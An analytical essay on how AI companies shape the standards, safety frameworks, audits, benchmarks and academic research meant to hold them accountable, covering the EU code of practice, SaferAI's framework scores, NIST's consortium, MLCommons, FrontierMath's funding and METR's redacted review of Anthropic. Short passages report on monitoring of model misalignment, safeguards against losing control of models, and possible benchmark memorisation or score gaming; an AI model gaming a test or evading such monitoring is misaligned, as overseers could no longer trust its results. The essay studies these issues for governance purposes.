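Official guidance can narrow the range of readings. Commitment 8 of the code requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk, from oversight to assurance, and to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's October 2026 report on this commitment interprets it using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, then gives companies priorities and a detailed checklist. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because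 it finds that they most need clarification.

Anthropic's safety framework of May 2025 illustrates why a checklist was needed. The framework created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models and oversees the framework itself. Outside assessors could not tell whether this officer was supposed to make risky decisions or challenge them. If the same person does both, nobody independent is checking those decisions. A checklist makes such an arrangement easier to spot, but this one consists of recommendations and came out 15 months after the code, when companies had already assigned these roles.

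### Twelve safety frameworks compared

Safety frameworks are the best evidence of how differently companies carry out the same promise, which some made at the 2024 Seoul summit and others joined later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that existed at the time. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, had made the promise but published no framework.

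The researchers, at the safety organisation SaferAI, scored frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the criterion to the highest standard, and wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will".

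| Company | Score | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Signed |
| OpenAI | 33% | Signed |
| G42 | 24% | Not on the list |
| Meta | 21% | Refused |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Signed (as Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | Signed |
| Amazon | 18% | Signed |
| xAI | 16% | Signed the safety chapter only |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Not on the list |
| Magic | 11% | Not on the list |
| Naver | 10% | Not on the list |
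| Cohere | 8% | Signed |

A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The Seoul promise was loose enough for Cohere to publish a framework that scores 8%, but that looseness does not explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the same promise, wrote frameworks that score about four times as much.

Signing the EU code did not reliably predict a company's score. Meta refused to sign and scored about as well as Google, while Cohere signed and scored lowest. However, signatories may keep a separate document for legal purposes, and the study did not score the one Anthropic published in December 2025.

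Almost all the frameworks shared three weaknesses. Nine companies had no process for discovering kinds of risk not listed in advance, and the other three barely mentioned one. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Companies may not have chosen this last gap, since researchers don't yet know which safeguards are effective.

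Companies used their discretion to set different thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For deliberate misuse, xAI set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. xAI's stricter threshold may not lead to stricter conduct, however, since xAI also had the lowest score for treating risks, at 5%, and neither company stated what probability of such an attack it would accept.

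Some companies also assessed their own risk relative to that of competitors. Anthropic's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in a later version. This reasoning makes sense for each company individually, but if several follow it, one careless developer can lead them all to lower their safeguards.

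Changes within a single company come closer to testing whether a company's interpretation of the Seoul promise matters, because the company and the promise stay the same. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. The final version also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the safeguards. It is unknown whether the draft's thresholds would have delayed Grok 4.

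A company may weaken the wording of its safety policy because it has found that its first threshold measured the wrong thing. Anthropic explained at length why it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally from the version of its policy released in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable explanation for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether those companies were correcting a mistake or retreating from safety.

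The scores need some caution because they measure what companies wrote, and a company can do more or less than it promises. For instance, xAI released Grok 4 without the report of test results it had committed to. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and took the criteria from an earlier paper that shares authors with this one. Another project, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of safety practices and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The ranking therefore depends heavily on what one counts, but the companies' promises differ enough to support the claim that adopted texts leave them real choices.

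### The postponed high-risk duties

Companies can also ask for more time. In his criticism of the EU code, Kaplan pointed to "Stop the Clock", a petition by 40 large businesses for a pause in the AI Act. That November the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of harmonised standards. According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, a transition period would begin once the standards were ready, and the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as assessing people's creditworthiness.

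The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, six days before the first of them would have applied.

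The fixed dates remove an incentive to delay the standards. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that disliked the duties could have postponed them by prolonging arguments in JTC 21. Delay in the committee now mainly leaves companies less time to use the standards before the duties begin, unless the EU postpones the duties again.

It is hard to assign the delay to one stage. The official reasons, given in the regulation's recitals, are late standards, the late creation of national authorities, and the risk of a significant rise in costs. Companies had no control over how fast governments set up authorities. They may have helped delay the standards, for example in the long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, but a shortage of experts also contributed. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, offers a more political explanation, relating the changes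 to a growing debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness with public protection.

Company requests alone don't seem to have been enough to win a delay. Kaplan cited the petition while attacking the code for general-purpose models, yet the EU left the duties for those models in place. Their developers had a finished code to follow, whereas suppliers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards. The comparison is imperfect because the duties for general-purpose models had already applied for a year, and suspending a rule is harder than postponing one. Still, it seems the delay for high-risk systems would not have happened without late standards, though lobbying may have affected its length. If so, slow drafting gave companies a chance to push for a delay after the Act had become law, and they took it.

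Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. Raposo (2026), however, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay has only given the EU more time, as she writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

For some products the delay could last much longer than 16 months. A supplier that lawfully put a system on the market before a cut-off date in the Act may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Suppose a supplier of hiring software releases a version just before the cut-off and then updates it every month. The supplier is the first to judge whether each change is significant. If it decides that twelve small updates do not add up to a significant change, the software could escape the duties for years,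 until an authority disagrees.

The amendment also leaves other judgements to companies. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for suppliers' plans for monitoring their systems after sale, and will instead publish a voluntary one by September 2027. According to the recitals, this gives suppliers flexibility to tailor their plans, but it will also make the plans harder to compare.

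### State laws that enforce companies' own promises

Laws in three American states are narrowing companies' discretion. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

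These laws do more to expose companies' choices than to restrict them. Anyone can read a published framework, and companies must report incidents by a deadline instead of choosing when to disclose them. But California lets developers set their own thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. The fines are also small. For a developer just above New York's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

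Enforcing a company's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer risks a fine for skipping one test if its framework says that outsiders "will" test every new model, but not if it says only that the developer "may" invite them. Regulators could counter this by requiring certain commitments from every developer. They could start with provisions that at least one company has already adopted, since its competitors would find it hard to call those impossible.

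### What an auditor would need to see

A published framework cannot show whether the company follows it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety claims. Depending on the audit, this could include a model's internal workings and training, how the company divides computing power between projects, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. The audits would also cover models used only internally, since a model can cause harm or be stolen before its release.

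The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, they get more confidential access and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

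A company can change a model's safeguards the week after an audit, and an annual audit on its own would miss most such changes. Under the proposal, findings would lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and a major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

Companies could regain some discretion by choosing their auditor. Suppose three firms offer audits and one of them is known to accept any safeguard that the developer calls "adequate". A developer that hires this firm gets a clean report on a model that another firm would fail. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend urgently looking for alternatives to having the company pay, and creating a body to oversee the auditors, as the United States has for the auditors of listed companies.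 Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers and would gain business from compulsory audits, though these restrictions would also apply to their own employers.

An audit's scope may matter even more than who conducts it. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's conduct with regulations and industry best practices as well as its own policies. If an audit checks only compliance with the company's own policies, a developer whose framework scores 8% could pass every year by meeting its limited commitments.

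## Evaluation consortia and benchmarks

For the tests that auditors use, agenda-setting means choosing the risks, drafting means building the test, and implementation means running it and publishing the result. Suppose a consortium designs a test for hiring software. A supplier of that software gains if the test covers offensive language but not unequal shortlisting. It also gains if the scoring rule uses a single error rate for all applicants, which can hide a high rate for women. If suppliers run the test themselves, they can keep a bad result private.

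### NIST's consortium under a new name

NIST convened a consortium of more than 280 organisations to work alongside the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and changed its purpose.

NIST says the consortium will now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and will promote AI developed in the United States. FedScoop reports that the change followed a government recommendation and describes it as part of a trend away from safety. Some safety work continues, as one of the six task groups will resume earlier work on chemical and biological security. NIST attributes the new direction to a presidential order and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Companies may have influenced that plan, but the government made the decision.

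Members contribute expertise, products, data or models, and NIST admits suitable applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* mention no vote for members. NIST had already chosen the six task groups when it invited new members to apply.

One group will write "zero drafts", which are early versions of standards that NIST passes on to private standards bodies. Drafting inside the consortium therefore sets the agenda for a later committee. ISO/IEC 42001 showed how useful it can be to have a text ready when a committee starts work.

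Outsiders will find it hard to learn who contributed what to a zero draft. Under the amended membership agreement, members may make only one prescribed public statement about the consortium, and they must send opinion pieces to NIST for clearance. These rules apply equally to companies and their critics, but they probably disadvantage the critics more, because publicity is often the main way a campaign group can put pressure on an agency.

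The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The center evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers and focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

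CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had recently begun informally supervising its staff. Some critics fear that the centre will soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention.

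OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that companies don't simply want weak testers. But a developer may also prefer one federal tester to several demanding states. The public cannot yet judge what federal testing involves. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the most advanced models but had not released it by 10 September.

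### Who votes in MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum

MLCommons is a member-funded engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Its voting rules, set out in *Get Involved*, favour companies. A company and a charity with 50 employees each would pay the same $18,000 joining fee and $18,000 a year, but only the company could vote. Government bodies cannot vote either. Academics can join free as individual members and vote after six months. MLCommons had announced higher dues from June 2025, so these sums may be out of date.

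The membership page does not specify what members vote on, so the votes may have little effect on any particular test. The working group behind AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, is also open to non-members. A charity can therefore argue about the test there without paying $36,000 in its first year, if it can spare someone with the technical knowledge to follow the discussion.

The Frontier Model Forum has no such mixture. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it, and their representatives govern it. They compare methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. There is a good reason to keep some of these discussions private, because if one trick gets around the safeguards of four chatbots, their developers need to discuss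 it before it becomes public. That reason is much weaker for discussions of how much risk should lead a developer to delay a model's release.

| Body | Members | Resources | Who decides | Can non-company members vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Companies, universities, civil society groups and others | Members' expertise, products, data and models | NIST chooses members and task groups | NIST describes no vote for any member |
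| MLCommons | Companies, academics, non-profits, public bodies and individuals | Membership dues | Voting members, with working groups developing the tests | Academics can; non-profits, public bodies and individuals cannot |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Membership fees | Representatives of the member companies | It has none |

Academics in MLCommons are thus the only non-company members with a clear right to vote, and they vote within the body that builds the tests. None of the three bodies gives them a vote on whether a developer tests an unreleased model or how the developer responds to a bad score.

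### How scoring rules change a grade

AILuminate shows how much a test's builders can decide. The first full version, from December 2024, covered twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Testers sent a chatbot thousands of prompts and used other AI models to judge its answers. The chatbot received one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent".

Most of the grades compared the chatbot with a reference based on small, freely downloadable models. A chatbot was "Good" if it gave between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "Fair" if it gave up to three times as many. For example, a chatbot that answers 2.5% of the prompts unsafely would be "Fair" if the reference does so for 1% (2.5 times as many), but "Good" if the reference does so for 2% (1.25 times as many).

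A relative scale is useful because nobody knows what rate of unsafe answers is acceptable, and comparing a model with existing ones at least shows what is achievable. But a company that wanted a better grade could argue for a weaker reference instead of changing its model. There is no evidence that any company did this.

Judging the answers is difficult too. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed a developer of a mental health benchmark who had found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. The developer's team held training sessions and several rounds of labelling to increase agreement. Another interviewee thought such disagreement was worth keeping, because people in different parts of the world recognise different stereotypes.

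How developers handle disagreement among experts affects what a test can detect. Dropping every question on which the experts disagree makes the test more consistent, but may leave few of the hard cases. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels and many excluded borderline items.

The people who choose the benchmark's twelve harms and reference models may also be preparing part of a future standard. MLCommons takes part in ISO's work, citing the truism that "standards are made by those in the room", and reports that its risk and reliability group develops methods that directly inform standards.

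### What OpenAI's money bought in FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over company funding of a benchmark concerns mathematics rather than safety. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult, original problems by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

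Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying for the project. In January 2025 Epoch AI explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

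The funding clearly affected the benchmark's topic, access to the problems, and disclosure. OpenAI helped decide the topic by commissioning a set of hard mathematics problems. It also got access that its competitors lacked. Even without training on the answers, a developer who can study the problems may learn which skills to improve or which settings give the best score. The contract also controlled disclosure, which took away the contributors' chance to refuse. A mathematician who objected to working for an AI developer could have declined in the summer of 2024, but not after handing over the problems.

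Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and obtained a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's result was for an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. The lower score shows that the public product did not match the announcement, but the dispute did not show that OpenAI had falsified its score or trained on the answers.

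Epoch AI planned a better check, a set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had memorised answers should do much worse on these. However, the check can detect only large differences. A model that solves 25% of such problems without memorised answers could score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on a random 50 by chance. A score of 18% would therefore not show that the model had memorised answers, though a score of 2% would be suspicious.

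### What benchmark developers cannot see

OpenAI was known to have used FrontierMath, but the benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed often did not know whether anyone was using theirs. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, held five interviews of about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Four interviewees worked in industry at the time and one in academia. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

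One of the five interviewees had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". The lack of feedback also removed the motive for maintaining it. Only one interviewee regularly updated a benchmark, and the other four had no plans to. The one who did estimated an expiry date for each data set, because published questions may end up in the training data of developers' next models.

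The industry interviewees did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They described internal tests that draw on user logs, user feedback and "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies have good reasons to prefer these tests, since logs show what customers actually ask and a company can revise an internal test as soon as people find a new way around its safeguards.

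Outside developers cannot easily find out what such tests contain, which failures they have revealed, or what result would stop a release. They also lack the user data needed to check whether their own questions have become unrealistic. For example, an academic's bias test for hiring software may include only obvious insults, while employers mostly ask the software to rank people with career gaps. The supplier can see this in its logs and could know for years that the test misses the problem.

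Li and colleagues' five interviews offer some evidence of how a published test can diverge from practice, but they can't establish how often this happens. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own contacts and social media, and they warn that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent. None of the benchmarks they describe concerned cyberattacks or biological weapons, where companies may depend more on outside experts.

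One interviewee also suspected that companies develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". If that is right, a company could help build a strict public test, advertise its score and make its decisions on other grounds. But a company may also ignore a public benchmark because it has a better one of its own.

Li and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as NIST could collect information on how companies use benchmarks and pass it on. NIST's consortium includes both companies and the intended recipients of this information. But NIST is a less promising channel than it was in 2024, because it limits what members may say in public and CAISI has decided to stop publishing research.

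### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, had much more access to a company than those benchmark developers did. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

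METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

Readers received this estimate without most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

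This is a serious safety reason. If Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of AI research, publishing it would help every competitor do the same, including less careful ones. The reason also fits Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. But the same information is commercially valuable, and a company with no interest in safety would also want to keep it secret. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed, or whether Anthropic could have released some of the evidence without helping anyone.

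Because of the redactions, readers can't check METR's judgement where it matters most. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmark data that Bot Mutiny summarises also leave room for disagreement. Anthropic's own index gives a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but a comparison that includes other developers' models gives 1.4. A reader inclined to believe the lower figure would want to see the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on about two, but much of it is missing.

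A gap in the public evidence can also make a company look safer than it is. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording is consistent with the central estimate but leaves out this doubt. However, Anthropic also said in the private version that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

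METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report, so it could compare them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its October 2026 review of the report's misalignment section, METR found the private evidence less reassuring than the public evidence. Examples missing from the public version led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

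Redaction mattered less in METR's spring study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A company can also keep evidence from the public without redacting the evaluator's text. According to METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether it was right to leave that evidence out.

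### Does control of access decide everything?

The evidence on testing suggests that company input matters most during implementation. Outsiders can join the AILuminate working group, academics can vote in MLCommons, and any researcher can publish a new benchmark. But they have no comparable way to make a developer use a benchmark or release its internal results. The industry staff in Li and colleagues' study relied on their own tests, and Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public would see.

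This comparison may understate company influence on agenda-setting, because METR could report that Anthropic had removed evidence, but nobody reports a test that was never proposed. For instance, CAISI's focus on demonstrable risks could mean that no government test covers harms that build up slowly. Evidence that developers had asked for that focus would considerably strengthen the case that company input shapes standards and research during agenda-setting.

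A more fundamental objection is that whoever controls access controls all three stages. A developer can let evaluators study cyberattacks but refuse a study of its internal monitoring. It can withhold the unreleased model they need to try out their tasks, and it can require the right to redact their findings as a condition of access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. "Entirely" is too strong because government bodies also test models, but one of them, CAISI, also needs the developer's agreement.

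The objection is less convincing for tests of released products. Anyone with an account can send prompts to a chatbot, and researchers can download many models and test them on their own computers, so developers have little control over the topics or scoring of these tests. They have much more control over a study of their internal research, because the evaluator needs access to their records and staff.

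Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks, but readers still didn't get to see most of the key evidence. A company can let an evaluator see a lot while tightly restricting what the evaluator publishes. But Anthropic might have shown METR less if it had been unable to redact anything, so a ban on redactions could produce an account that is complete but based on much weaker evidence.

Laws that require audits may compel companies to give auditors some access, but they will not necessarily make the auditors' evidence public. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, making them less dependent on the companies they assess. The clearinghouse would still have to settle what evaluators may publish, preferably before they start, while they can refuse a bad agreement. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted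 evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Without that right, readers could have assumed the published evidence was complete.

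## Academic partnerships and the choice of research questions

A company that pays for university research can choose the topic, which is agenda-setting; influence the study's design, which is drafting; and control publication and promote the results, which are both implementation. "Academic capture" came up in ten of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews and could involve any of these activities. A contract that protects publication does not stop the company from choosing the topic.

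### Four points at which a sponsor can act

Suppose a maker of hiring software offers a university €200,000 for research on correcting errors in applicants' records. The researcher who wins the grant may design the study freely and publish any result. But the researcher had planned to study whether rejected applicants can find out why the software turned them down, and drops that project because nobody will fund it. The company has changed the research agenda without restricting anyone. Two years later, a standards committee looking for evidence will find a good method for correcting records but nothing about rejected applicants. If the researcher had already planned to study records, the grant would only have made that project bigger.

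Sponsors can affect a study's design without being dishonest. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials. Most of the industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own products or with a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be accurate without showing whether a competitor's drug works better. An AI company that gives a researcher free access to its model is a harder case, because the study might not happen otherwise. Nobody dictates the design, but the researcher tests that model instead of a rival's and sees only its answers, not its inner workings.

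A clause that delays publication can protect the public or harm it. A company might ask to see a paper 60 days before it appears. If the paper explains how to get weapons instructions out of a chatbot, the company can use the delay to fix the fault. But if a public enquiry on a standard closes during those 60 days, the committee won't receive the finding in time. OpenAI's contract for the FrontierMath benchmark restricted only the timing of Epoch AI's disclosure of its funder, which was enough to keep many contributors from knowing who the funder was.

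A company can promote research that it didn't pay for. Suppose ten independent teams test a method for removing bias from hiring software, and only one finds that it works well. The software's supplier sends that one paper to every member of a standards committee. Everything in the paper is true, and funding disclosure rules don't apply, but the committee gets a misleading picture of the evidence.

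### Evidence from health research

The best evidence on the link between sponsors and research topics comes from a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Of the 36 studies they found, 19 compared the topics of research with different sponsors and showed that companies favoured work on things they could sell. The other 17 analysed internal industry documents, which described how companies had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions.

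This scoping review maps the available studies without combining them into one estimate, so it does not show how large the effect is. The 19 comparisons show only that funding and topics are correlated. The internal documents are better evidence of intent, but companies seldom release such papers willingly. Tobacco companies had to hand over millions of pages after lawsuits in the 1990s, and *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* relies on those pages for its entire account of how the industry developed its results. Industries that end up in court may have behaved worse than most.

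Fabbri also studied research that food companies sponsored. About 40% of the projects concerned physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. That pattern would suit a company that sells processed food, but the percentages cover only sponsored projects, and the same researchers might have studied exercise without the sponsorship.

Researchers disagree about how far ties to industry distort university research. According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, some studies found that working with industry skewed academic agendas towards private needs, while others found no significant skew. Many of these studies relied on the accounts of the researchers involved, who may not notice what has influenced their choices.

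The evidence on results is stronger. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of drug and device trials. The update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to have favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If 60 of 100 independent trials had favourable results, about 76 of 100 sponsored trials would.

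An earlier version of the review also found that sponsored studies were less likely to detect harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, but the estimate in the 2017 update was too uncertain to confirm this. Companies might get better results partly because they test drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes the association between sponsorship and favorable results as independent of a study's methodological quality, and points instead to design choices and sponsors' suppression of unwelcome results.

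The Cochrane review provides little evidence about how research topics are chosen, because every trial in it tested whether a treatment works. It is most relevant to AI when a company pays for a test of its own product, such as a safeguard against misuse. A committee would then have reason to look for tests of the same safeguard by people with other funding.

### What researchers have measured in AI

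Companies' share of AI research has grown greatly. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) provides the standard figures, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) provides some newer ones.

| Measure | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | Allen and Taufer |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who join companies | 21% in 2004, almost 70% in 2020 | No newer figure |
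| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry author | 22% in 2000, 38% in 2020 | No newer figure |
| Models from industry | 11% of the largest in 2010, 96% in 2021 | Nearly 90% of notable models in 2024; none from universities |
| Computing power | Industry's models 29 times larger than universities' on average in 2021 | A typical academic could use about four specialised AI chips at a time in 2024 |

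The two figures for models measure different things, so the change from 96% to 90% doesn't mean that universities are catching up. The gap also affects which topics researchers pursue, without companies having to ask them to drop any. Ahmed told the Financial Times that many researchers had abandoned lines of work because they felt unable to compete with industry, according to beSpacific's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*.

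Newer figures on authorship vary with the papers counted. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that joint papers by companies and universities have become more common at leading AI conferences since 2017 and 2018. But in Trišović and Sivaloganathan's *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026), which covers scientific papers that cite large AI models, the share of computer science papers with an industry author fell from 19% in 2018–2022 to 9% in 2023–2025. Many scientists now use a company's model without working with its staff.

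Companies are much less dominant as a source of grants. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022. Companies funded 10% of the papers, while public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because acknowledgements miss some support, but they suggest that universities depend on companies more for models and computing power than for money.

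The dependence may be greater among people who study AI's effects on society. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that 58% of AI ethics faculty at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from large technology companies. The figure counts anyone with at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 who had ever won a grant or award from such a company, so a professor who won one small award ten years earlier counts the same as one whose whole laboratory runs on company money. Abdalla and Abdalla also point out that these companies fund AI research in general, so ethics researchers may receive the money for other work.

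Companies' own researchers choose different safety topics from academics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities and found that company research increasingly concentrates on testing models and on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. Research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities.

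A keyword search of the same papers found that 53 university papers (1.5%) and eight company papers (0.5%) mentioned misinformation. Companies did relatively more on factual and coding errors, with 24 papers (1.6%) against 28 from universities (0.8%). That fits a commercial explanation, since customers complain about wrong answers. But Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy, common in the field, that emphasises catastrophic risks from the model itself and has influenced universities too. Even universities devoted only 6% of their papers to the high-risk uses and problems in the search, compared with 4% for companies. One reason could be that academics can't get the data.

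### Did the money change the topics?

Funding and research topics may be linked because a company persuades researchers to change topic, or because it pays people who were already working on topics it likes.

Suppose 100 researchers study bias in hiring software, half working on errors in the data and half on discrimination against applicants. A company gives grants to 20 of the researchers who work on data, and nobody changes topic. All of the funded researchers study data, compared with 30 of the 80 others (38%), and a critic could present this difference as strong evidence that money changes topics.

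The grants can still change the field. If each funded researcher uses the money to train two students, 40 more people study errors in the data, and that topic's share of the field rises from 50% to 64% (90 of 140). If the 40 students had split evenly between the two topics, the share would have stayed at 50%. A company can therefore redirect a field by choosing whom to fund, even if every researcher in it can truthfully say that the company never influenced their work.

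*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and other prominent journals. For 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. Social media companies would presumably prefer research on their users to research on their products.

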